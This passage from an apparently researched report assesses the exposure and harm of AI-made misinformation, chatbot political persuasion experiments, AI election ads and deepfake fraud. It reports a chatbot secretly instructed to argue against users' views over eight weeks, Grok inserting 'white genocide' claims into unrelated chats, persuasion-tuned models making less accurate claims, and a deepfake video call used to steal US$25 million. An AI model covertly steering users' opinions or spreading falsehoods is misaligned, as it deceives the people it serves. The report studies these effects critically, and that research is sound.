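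These ratings are a weak substitute for asking viewers. The researchers told the model that every post had already been identified as misleading, which may have made it rate posts as less believable than an ordinary user would. Three people then compared 100 pairs of posts, each containing one the model had rated low for believability and one it had rated high. They agreed with the model 83% of the time (guessing would give 50%), the lowest agreement for any characteristic tested. This supports using the ratings as a rough guide to which posts look more plausible, but it provides little evidence about the medium category and none about how many users were fooled.

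Even rough ratings can change the comparison, though. If impressions were spread evenly across the believability ratings within each group, the average AI-made post would have about 650,000 impressions of content rated medium or high, and the average other post about 770,000. The AI-made posts' 40% lead would become a deficit of about 16%. If only content rated high were counted, AI-made posts would lead by 50%, with about 177,000 impressions to 118,000. An analyst could therefore present AI fakes as either more or less dangerous than other misleading posts by choosing which ratings to count.

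The assumption of an even spread is also partly wrong. Drolsbach and colleagues found that posts of medium or high believability got fewer impressions than otherwise similar posts of low believability. People may enjoy looking at an absurd picture they would never mistake for a real one.

### A virality score made of likes, reposts and replies

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied misleading images and videos on X up to January 2026. They matched about 152,000 notes to posts, including notes that never became public. They sorted the posts into AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned, which means real footage or pictures with a false description. Each post then received an interaction score:

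A = reposts + likes + replies

The researchers called a post viral if its score was above the 99th percentile for images or videos in that month, which puts it in the top 1%. They then calculated a "virality share" for each category:

V = category's share of viral posts / category's share of all posts

A value of 1 means a category goes viral as often as expected from how common it is. AI-made images averaged 1.56 and AI-made videos 1.25. Miscaptioned images and videos were slightly below 1, at 0.91 and 0.97. But miscaptioned content was so common that it still made up more than half of the viral images, while AI-made images made up roughly a quarter.

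The averages depend on few posts. The dataset has roughly 2,000 image entries a month for the period analyzed, so only about 20 a month can be viral. AI-made images would account for about three of those 20 if they went viral at the average rate, and a virality share of 1.56 raises that to about five. For videos, the difference is about one extra viral post a month. AI-made posts were overrepresented in most months, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the values are imprecise.

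The score is also based on engagement rather than exposure. Chrysidis and colleagues collected view counts but left them out of the formula. A fake with 2 million views and 30,000 interactions would therefore score higher than one with 5 million views and 10,000 interactions, although the second had more than twice the exposure.

Likes probably dominate the score. In the data from Drolsbach and colleagues, likes outnumber reposts by about seven to one. Their averages imply 5.1 likes and 0.58 reposts per thousand impressions for AI-made posts, compared with 4.8 likes and 0.69 reposts for other misleading posts. Users were thus slightly more likely to like an AI-made post they saw, but about 17% less likely to repost it. Chrysidis and colleagues found a similar pattern, with AI-made posts attracting more likes relative to reposts and replies than miscaptioned ones did. A score that adds likes,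 reposts and replies therefore favors AI-made posts, and some of the likes may come from people who knew the picture was fake and enjoyed it.

Their timing data give more cause for concern. For half of the AI-made videos with notes, the first note took more than 11 hours, compared with about nine hours for miscaptioned videos. If AI fakes spread as fast as the false articles that Tokita and colleagues studied, most of the people likely to believe one will see it before anyone writes a note, and the note may take even longer to appear publicly.

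### How the British study judges potential harm

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that was or might have been made with AI. Full Fact's staff assessed every item with a harm model that Cunliffe-Jones had developed over four years, and the researchers did not calculate a score. The model's three main questions, in order, are whether the claim is substantively false, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people can and will act on it.

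Between the first and second questions, the fact-checkers consider whether acting on the claim would have serious consequences. They draw on 14 points of evidence, including the size and type of the audience, signs of whether people found the claim credible, and whether it fits a wider false narrative. An item has "substantive potential" for harm only if it passes every stage and earlier research has linked similar claims to similar harm.

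| Reason for ruling an item out | Items ruled out | Items left | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | 95 | A fake image of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when US forces had in fact detained him |
| Acting on it would have no serious consequence | 19 | 76 | A supercar that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | 52 | A cruise ship dumping waste into the sea |
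| Believers lacked the ability or motivation to act | 6 | 46 | Hurricane Melissa seen from a plane |

The study found 46 items with potential for specific harm and 66 with little or none. The last stage probably ruled out only six items because the fact-checkers applied the questions in order. Many of the 60 items they had already excluded might have failed the last stage too.

The 46 items had 78 potential consequences between them, including riots, abuse, fraud and damage to health. Half of these would affect all or much of society, for example through gradual changes in political attitudes, and are among the hardest to confirm or rule out.

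At least 48 of the other 66 items were substantively false, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues hold that every such claim gives the public a little more reason to distrust information in general. They treat this as a separate, broad effect. An analyst who counted lost trust as a harm would classify many more of the 112 items as harmful.

### Items with more than a million views

Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and most of those 22 had little or no potential for specific harm. A million views alone therefore doesn't make a fake harmful, but views could still help predict harm, because most of the less popular items also had little potential for it.

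The study reports that "more than half" of the 22 were in the low-potential group but gives no exact number. The conclusion depends heavily on that number:

| Low-potential items among the 22 most viewed | Share of the 22 | Share of the other 90 | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 55% | 60% | Popular fakes are slightly more likely to have potential for harm |
| 13 | 59% | 59% | Popularity makes no difference |
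| 18 | 82% | 53% | Popular fakes are much less likely to have potential for harm |

Fakes with similar view counts can differ in their potential for harm. The cruise-ship video had more than 1.8 million views, and the fact-checkers put it in the low-potential group. An AI-made image of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital had more than 1.7 million, but they judged that it could help to trigger or justify violence. The hospital image depicted a threat from a group that many people already feared, in a country that had seen riots in 2024.

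Some items with small audiences also had potential for harm. An image of police officers kneeling before a group of Muslims had almost 160,000 views on X, and the fact-checkers judged that it could reduce trust in the police. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views online, but journalists discussed it and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions. The view count leaves out people who heard about the video from those discussions. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues add that a false claim may cause harm even if only one person believes it, provided that person has enough power.

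### The cruise ship and the hurricane

The cruise-ship video shows brown sludge pouring from a liner into the sea. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues reasoned that thousands of people would have to believe it and change their behavior before cruise companies suffered. They found "overwhelming scepticism" in the replies and concluded that too few people had believed the video for that to happen.

According to Full Fact's original fact check, *Video showing cruise ship spilling waste into the sea isn’t real* (2025), however, many users seemed to believe the video was real. Facebook commenters called it "disgusting" and said the owners should face "triple fines". Both accounts could be accurate if different copies drew different comments, or if skeptics commented later. The study does not mention the discrepancy.

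Even if the replies were skeptical, thousands of people could have believed the video. If the 1.8 million views came from 900,000 people and 95% of them recognized the fake, 45,000 would still have believed it. A better reason to expect little harm is that few of those believers would have acted on it. Full Fact noted that the ship had no visible identifying markings, so an angry viewer would not have known which company to boycott. The fact-checkers probably put the video in the right group, but the answer to the third question supports that choice better than the answer to the second.

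The Hurricane Melissa video appears to show the eye of the storm through a plane window as the hurricane approached Jamaica in October 2025. Martin (2025), in *AI-generated video of Hurricane Melissa goes viral*, reported that the video was attracting millions of views. Many people who responded thought it was real. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues put it in the low-potential group because most of those who believed it lived outside the hurricane's path and could not have endangered themselves by acting on it.

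View counts do not show how many viewers were in Jamaica, where a false belief about the storm could have been dangerous. Even there, the video would mainly have persuaded people that a huge hurricane was coming, which was true. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* describes Melissa as the strongest storm to hit Jamaica in modern history. The fact-checkers could therefore have ruled the video out at the first question, as they did with the image of Maduro. The outcome would have been the same, but the example shows how much the questions leave to judgment.

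Full Fact traced the earliest copy it could find to a TikTok account that labeled the video an AI simulation in its caption. A view total that included this post would combine people who were shown that label with people who saw unlabeled copies.

The video's marginal effect was probably also small, because people looking for dramatic footage of the storm would have found plenty of misleading clips made without AI. Full Fact examined a widely shared compilation of 16 clips and found that 15 had been online since before the hurricane. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* reports that most clips in a viral compilation had already been used as footage of other storms. Together, old and AI-made clips could still have made real footage of the damage harder to find, but testing one item at a time is likely to miss that harm.

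A fake image showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower on fire after an Iranian attack. People in Dubai knew that the tower was not burning, and people abroad who believed the image had little opportunity to act on it. The people best placed to act on a fake about a visible local event are often also the best placed to check it.

### Bias from studying only fakes that people noticed

All three studies depend on someone having noticed that a post was false, and crude fakes are probably easier to notice. Suppose 1,000 AI fakes are circulating, half of them crude and half convincing. If people notice 60% of the crude ones and 20% of the convincing ones, researchers will collect 300 crude fakes and 100 convincing ones. They would conclude that three-quarters of AI fakes are crude, when the true share is half. This kind of selection could partly explain the low believability of AI-made posts on X.

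The bias may be getting worse. Chrysidis and colleagues tested automated detectors on AI-made images from their dataset. One specialized detector, RINE, recognized 75% of the images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. If people also find newer images harder to recognize, a growing share of convincing fakes will be missing from such datasets. The researchers did not test this.

A Community Note becomes public only when people with different perspectives rate it helpful, so fakes that divide users along political lines may be less likely to get a public note. Drolsbach and colleagues used only posts with public notes and may therefore also have missed some of the most divisive fakes.

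Full Fact's selection of claims can also bias the results in the opposite direction. Full Fact favors claims that are spreading widely or could affect people's lives, which would make AI fakes as a whole look more harmful than they are. It also gives extra weight to content on Facebook and Instagram because it checks claims for their owner, Meta. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues warn against generalizing from such a sample, so their figure of 46 out of 112 (41%) does not estimate the share of all AI-generated misinformation that could cause harm.

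The 112 items leave out some kinds of harmful fakes, such as those depicting someone's sexual behavior. Such a fake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a model that usually counts harm only when people believe a claim could underestimate the damage.

The evidence that AI was involved is also uneven. Full Fact was certain in only 33 of the 112 cases and "almost certain", or close to it, in another 13. In the other 66, it called AI's role likely or possible, or did not assess the likelihood. Some recordings that imitate Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, may have been made by a human impressionist. A false announcement can do the same damage either way, but an analyst cannot attribute that damage to AI without knowing how the recording was made. The study does not report how many of the 46 potentially harmful items were among the 33 certain cases.

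### Replies and ratings as evidence of belief and harm

People who reply to a post are not a random sample of those who saw it. On X, AI-made posts received only about 5 likes per thousand impressions, and replying to a post takes more effort than liking one. Skeptics may also be more motivated to reply because they want to correct the mistake.

In an invented example, 100,000 people see a fake and 10,000 believe it. If one in 1,000 believers and one in 100 skeptics comment, the post gets 10 comments from believers and 900 from skeptics. About 99% of the comments are then skeptical, although a tenth of the audience was fooled. Comments would instead overstate belief if believers commented in outrage while skeptics scrolled past. Researchers could avoid both errors by showing each fake to a representative sample, much as Tokita and colleagues did with news articles.

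The study's "potential" for harm is also a judgment, not a measured effect. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who evaluated the harm model recognized that the complex judgments it requires could lead to inconsistent findings. In response, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues had reviewers check the ratings against the model's criteria, but do not report how often independent raters agreed.

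One of the 46 items was an AI-made image of a man resembling Arsen Ostrovsky, who was injured in the Bondi Beach mass shooting in December 2025. In the image, the man smiles as a woman applies fake blood to his face. Responses to the post included threats and antisemitic abuse. The fact-checkers judged that such abuse could have damaged Ostrovsky's health, but they found no evidence that it had. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say their findings show only that the conditions for harm were in place, and that proving actual harm would take further research.

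The ratings are still useful for deciding which fakes to investigate first. They distinguish the Birmingham hospital image from the cruise ship, which view counts cannot do. But adding up the 46 items would not give the total harm, because the study doesn't estimate the probability that any of them caused harm.

### Whether a larger supply means more exposure

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. One reason they gave was that people do not necessarily see more misinformation when more of it exists. False content was already abundant before generative AI, and people have limited time and attention. If demand limits how much false content people consume, additional fakes will mostly compete with existing ones or go unseen.

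Later data confirm that the supply of AI fakes has grown. Confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of Full Fact's checks during the study period, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that the figure would have been 8% a year earlier. Chrysidis and colleagues found a steady rise in notes about AI-made images and videos, with jumps around the release of popular tools such as OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator. Notes about edited content were fairly stable, and miscaptioned content remained the largest category.

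These figures count fact checks and notes, not exposure. They could rise because people post more AI fakes or because fact-checkers and users look harder for them. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues write that people in the UK are exposed to more AI-generated and AI-altered misinformation than ever before. That is plausible, but their study has no comparable view counts from earlier years to test it.

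Simon and his coauthors make an argument about misinformation as a whole, so even a proven increase in exposure to AI fakes would not refute it. Suppose users of a platform see 100 million misleading posts every month, and AI's share grows from 5% to 25%. Exposure to AI-made misinformation would rise fivefold, while total exposure to misinformation would not change. In the data from Drolsbach and colleagues, AI-made posts were about 7% of misleading posts but received 10% of the impressions. The data do not show whether the extra impressions would otherwise have gone to other misleading posts or to harmless ones.

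The argument about demand is most convincing for people who look for false claims that suit their politics, and less so for feeds that recommend posts users did not ask for. AI-made posts on X were more often about entertainment, so they may reach people who would never seek out political falsehoods. If so, AI could increase total exposure, though harm might grow more slowly because these posts tended to look less believable and less harmful.

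A larger supply could also expose people to similar claims more often without reaching more people. Of the 112 British items, 30 promoted one of two stories: that the authorities were imposing new charges and fines, or that they were restricting personal freedoms. Many used a fake Starmer voice and a nearly identical format. Someone who distrusted the government could have come across a fake flight limit, a fake tax on Christmas decorations and a fake ban on carrying hot drinks in public. Each video might have a modest view count, and the group might reach few new people, but the message would become more familiar to those who saw several. The experiments on repetition mostly repeated the same statement, so they provide weaker evidence about different claims that support the same story.

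To find out whether AI has increased total exposure to misinformation, researchers would need to know what share of all views went to misinformation before and after AI tools spread. They could estimate that share from repeated random samples weighted by views, but not from collections of flagged posts.

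## Chatbot persuasion experiments: effects when exposure is guaranteed

The studies of AI fakes on X and in Britain had view counts but did not directly measure how many viewers changed their minds. Persuasion experiments do measure how far a message changes opinions, but the researchers pay participants to receive it. Because of this forced exposure, the experiments do not show how many people the message would reach in ordinary life.

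### Receiving a message and accepting it

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* uses a model that the political scientist John Zaller published in 1992 to explain the problem. In this model, people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. The average effect on a population is therefore the share of people who receive the message multiplied by the average change in opinion among them, as in the calculation for vaccine headlines. If 2% of voters have a conversation that moves them by 10 percentage points, the average change across all voters is 0.2 points. An experiment in which everyone has the conversation would measure a change of 10 points, and applying that result to the whole electorate would overestimate the effect by a factor of 50.

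Most academic experiments measure only the effect on people who receive the message, as do developers' own persuasion tests. One reason is that when few people in a study receive a message, its average effect across all participants is small and hard to detect. Detecting an effect 50 times smaller takes about 2,500 times as many participants.

### Chatbots against a video and campaign ads

The *Framework* paper reports two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total. The first tested ways to increase support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

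On an index of three questions with five-point scales, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points immediately and by 0.206 points five weeks later. The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from these, at 0.349 and 0.196 points. Just over half of each effect lasted five weeks, at least among the two-thirds of participants who answered the follow-up survey. Whether the chatbot described itself as an AI or as a human made no difference.

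The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign ads on immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the ads persuaded about the same share of people. On the five-point scale, the ads did 0.059 points better.

Neither experiment was designed to test false claims. The chatbots argued for policies, and changing someone's mind about college tuition does not harm them. The results are relevant because they show how much a conversation can change opinions, and because the researchers also estimated the cost of getting people to have one.

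### How recruitment enters the cost per persuaded voter

The paper estimates that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for standard campaign ads. Its method amounts to this formula:

C = c / (d × k)

In this formula, c is the cost of getting one person to receive the message, d is the effect in the survey, and k is the share of that effect that remains outside the survey. The researchers set d at 5 percentage points for both methods, roughly how much support for the tuition policy had risen at the five-week follow-up.

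For ads, they used political consultants' estimate of $50 per thousand YouTube impressions, or 5 cents each. They set k at 1%, the lowest guess from the 12 specialists they surveyed. Five cents divided by 0.0005 gives $100.

For chatbots, the researchers recruited people in three ways and assumed that the whole survey effect would remain, so k was 100%.

| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
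|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the chatbot cost only about 5 cents per conversation on Meta. Nearly all the rest of the money went on finding people willing to talk to it.

The Meta figures include any conversation in which the user typed at least one statement, whereas the typical survey participant typed about four. The campaign that offered $1 produced 102 such conversations, and in 73 of them the user typed at least two statements. Counting only those 73 would raise the estimate from $53 to about $74.

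The values of k affect the comparison much more. The specialists' median guess for ads was 14%, not 1%. At 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive. If chatbot conversations also kept only 14% of their survey effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

There is some reason to discount ads more heavily, because a person who types a reply has paid attention, while someone waiting for an ad to finish may be looking elsewhere. But the researchers found from transcripts that survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta, so 100% is probably too high for chatbots. The estimate also treats support for a policy in a survey as a vote, although a person can change their mind about tuition without changing how they vote.

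The recruitment figures are more useful than the final prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, fewer than one in a hundred had a conversation of two or more statements. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations, which would persuade about 57,000 people. An analyst who assumed that all 130 million had the conversation would predict that it persuaded 6.5 million, more than 100 times as many.

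The researchers conclude that ads are easier to use on a large scale. Their own assumptions weakly support this, since they estimate that a month of YouTube ads reaching 42 million people would win only 21,000 votes. With the specialists' median discount, the same ads would win 294,000 votes, which would support the conclusion much better.

### Newer models and larger experiments

Newer chatbots are more persuasive than campaign ads, so the earlier finding that they were no more persuasive is out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. On immigration, the four chatbots in the first of their two experiments raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, chatbots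 moved opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the minimum wage ad with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting an earlier result for the same ad.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which used 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British participants. Some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation. These messages moved opinions by about 7 points, and conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

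Their most important result for misinformation is that the methods that made models more persuasive also made the models' claims less accurate. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. A persuasive chatbot may therefore spread false claims even if nobody asks it to lie. But the effect on opinions doesn't show how many of those claims participants believed. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies were not more compelling than the truth.

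In their experiments for *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) did not find that interactive messages or messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If they are right, a post in a feed could have much of a chatbot's persuasive effect without the reader having to start a conversation.

In an experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), chatbots moved voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less. According to AEI, an American think tank, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes of conversation. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain (Nature Asia, 2025).

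Chatbots have also beaten skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage thus depended on participants reading long replies, which the researchers were paying them to do.

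These experiments justify a higher estimate of the effect per conversation than *Framework* did. On immigration, the newer chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than the video. But the Meta trial suggests that assuming everyone has the conversation can inflate an estimate more than a hundredfold, so better evidence about reach would improve the estimate much more than another test of persuasiveness.

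### Moving people who already agree

A change of opinion is also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects.

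Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signatures rose mainly among those who had. This is direct evidence for the first section's objection that a message can make existing believers act. Counting only new believers would have missed most of the effect on signatures.

But signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the researchers warn that their results may not apply to more demanding actions. They also suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to engage with it at all.

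### Whether people believe AI-made misinformation

Experiments on AI-made falsehoods usually ask people how accurate an item seems. The International Panel on the Information Environment reviewed 60 effects from such experiments, covering 33,801 participants, and the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarizes the main findings. People rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in earlier ones. They became more skeptical of false images and video, including deepfakes, over time.

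This pattern could bias estimates based on the fakes that people notice. The British fact checks and the Community Notes on X include many images, videos and voice recordings. If people have become warier of AI-made visuals while AI-written text has become more convincing, those collections may miss many of the items readers are most likely to believe. The evidence for this trend is indirect because studies from different years used different texts, pictures and participants.

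The review also covers countermeasures. Correcting a claim before people saw it reduced its perceived accuracy by a small to moderate amount, while the effect of labels varied widely. These studies made sure participants saw the corrections and labels, so both may be less effective on a real platform.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both of Zaller's steps with the same people. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At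 the end, some of this second group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. They estimate a shift of 1 point for the hidden campaign, which they could not distinguish from zero.

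Part of the difference came from the first step, exposure. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app to increase exposure. They were also paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

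The second step accounted for more of the difference. After adjusting for who had received the message, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, double the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. An analyst who knew exactly who had received the message but assumed it worked as well as in a survey would have overestimated its effect about fivefold.

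One reason may be that the hidden messages were short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect of an early mention could also have faded by the final survey, whereas participants answered questions about the open conversation immediately after it. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14. That group was not a random sample, so the figure is only weak evidence that fading mattered.

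More exposure did not clearly persuade people more. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

A company could make its chatbot raise the subject more often, but users might notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Even the restrained chatbot in the experiment seemed more biased to its users than the unmodified one, and they were less willing to keep using it. Their trust in it did not measurably change.

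The experiment could overstate or understate how persuasive chatbots can be. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which many Americans have no firm opinion, which should have made persuasion easier. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more cautious. The chatbot argued for or against a policy, so the experiment doesn't show how readily people would accept a false answer to a factual question.

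### Conversations missing from view counts

Exposure in this experiment was low for a subject that the chatbot had to bring up, but people also ask chatbots about politics themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, another candidate. Nothing in the story suggests that this advice rested on false information, but if it had, no feed or public view count would have recorded her exposure to it.

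Companies have published some figures on how common such conversations are. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that elections or voting were the subject of about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. The share was more than 5% on Election Day in November, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A measurement from an ordinary week would therefore have missed most of the exposure on Election Day, when false information about voting could do the most damage.

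The figures also depend on how researchers define a political conversation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that "politics and public record" made up about 0.5% of US conversations in Anthropic's public data for April and May. In the September data, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Most of that difference probably comes from the broader definition, not from growing interest in the election.

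Even a small share of chatbot conversations can involve many people. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million conversations on election day, 5% of them concern the election, and 2% of those contain a false answer that matters. That is 50,000 conversations, each with someone who asked a question and is likely to read the reply. At the rates invented for the water video in the first section, a fake would need more than 300,000 views to get that many people's attention.

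Researchers do not know how persuasive these answers are. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged and hard to persuade. This seems less likely to hold for obscure contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Many voters know little about judicial candidates, so one wrong answer could decide their vote. But requests for advice seem to be rare overall. Free Systems reports that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

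Counting every political conversation as exposure to misinformation would also be a mistake, because most people asked for information, and an accurate answer may replace a false one they would have found elsewhere. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Chatbots could therefore leave people with fewer false beliefs overall than the sources they would otherwise use, even if some chatbot answers do serious harm.

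To estimate that harm, researchers would need the number of conversations on a subject, which only the companies have, and the share of answers that are false. They could measure that share themselves by repeatedly asking chatbots the same questions, much as Velez and colleagues suggest auditors do to detect political bias. The conversation figures above cover only Claude, and people who use other chatbots may ask different questions.

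### Spending on AI-made election ads

Reports on AI in the 2026 US midterm elections often measured its scale in money. A week before the vote, eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had identified 220 political ads made at least partly with AI. The project estimated that the ads cost more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle.

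Spending can't be reliably converted into exposure because ad prices vary too much. At the consultants' price of $50 per thousand impressions, $137 million would buy about 2.7 billion impressions. At Google's lowest price for unskippable YouTube ads, $2.70 per thousand, it would buy about 51 billion. Neither figure measures how many different voters received the ads. Some of the ads also ran on television, which has its own prices, and spending doesn't account for anyone who saw an ad only because someone shared it.

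The $137 million total also doesn't measure spending on misinformation, because a campaign can use AI to make the background of an accurate ad. Some ads were clearly deceptive. One showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photo and playing a board game with cards reading "Death to America." The group behind it spent more than $92,000 on advertising against El-Sayed, less than 0.1% of the total.

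The ad also carried a notice that it was made with AI, as did 27% of the ads in the count. Some viewers may have known the scene was invented and still thought less of El-Sayed after watching it. Surveying viewers only on whether they thought the video was real would not measure that effect.

The increase since 2024 probably also overstates the marginal effect of AI. Campaigns bought airtime for attack ads long before they could generate video, and many would have run a conventional ad instead. Researchers at New York University's Center on Tech Policy expect AI-made ads to do more to mobilize voters and raise money than to change candidate preferences. If they are right, a poll of those preferences would miss most of the ads' effects, which would show up in turnout and donations.

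## Fraud and planted articles: harm with few recorded views

A fraud can succeed with a single viewer if that person controls enough money, whereas a political ad needs a large audience because each viewer has at most one vote. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, so the fake had only one viewer. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, to five bank accounts. Arup confirmed to CNN that May that it was the victim.

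AI probably made a difference in this case. Hong Kong police said the employee suspected a scam after receiving a message from the supposed finance chief about a secret transaction, but the video call removed that doubt. However, criminals have impersonated executives by email for years, and a good human impersonator on the phone might also have convinced the employee.

The size of the loss also depends on what happens after the victim is fooled. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore transferred about US$499,000 after a similar call with almost the same exposure, but this time police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money.

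### How officials attribute fraud losses to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 in which victims reported that AI was involved. Their losses came to nearly $900 million, about 4% of the almost $21 billion reported to the center that year.

These figures depend on what victims noticed. Victims may never learn that a voice was cloned, or may wrongly blame AI when the voice was a human actor's. Many also never file a complaint. Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not show how much harm AI added, because some of the victims would have lost money to an ordinary scam anyway.

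British estimates of fraud losses do not separate out AI's share. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by a committee of Ofcom, the communications regulator, for the estimate that online scams and cyber-enabled fraud cost the UK economy about £14.7 billion a year. Individuals lose nearly £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams. If AI were decisive in 1% of those losses, it would account for about £13 million a year, but nobody has established the real percentage.

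Many frauds take place in private conversations, which public view counts don't include. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The scammers manually prompted ChatGPT to write some of their material and used an automated chatbot to draw in targets.

Views are more informative when a fraud starts with a public post. One item in the British study was a fake BBC article claiming that police had arrested Martin Lewis, a well-known personal finance adviser, for encouraging people to use a cryptocurrency trading platform. More views would have given the scammers more chances to find a victim, but the loss depends on how many readers sent money and how much they had. If 20 people lose £500 each, the total is £10,000. The Times reported in June 2026 that one victim of a Facebook fraud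 had lost £50,000, five times that total.

### A false claim that reached a president

A false claim may do the most harm when it reaches someone with power over other people's lives. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues use a case from South Africa to show how a little-known falsehood can change national policy. In the 1990s, a small group of scientists and activists argued that HIV did not cause AIDS. Few South Africans knew of the claim, but it reached Thabo Mbeki, who became president in 1999. His government questioned the safety of antiretroviral drugs and delayed supplying them, including those that stop a mother from passing HIV to her baby.

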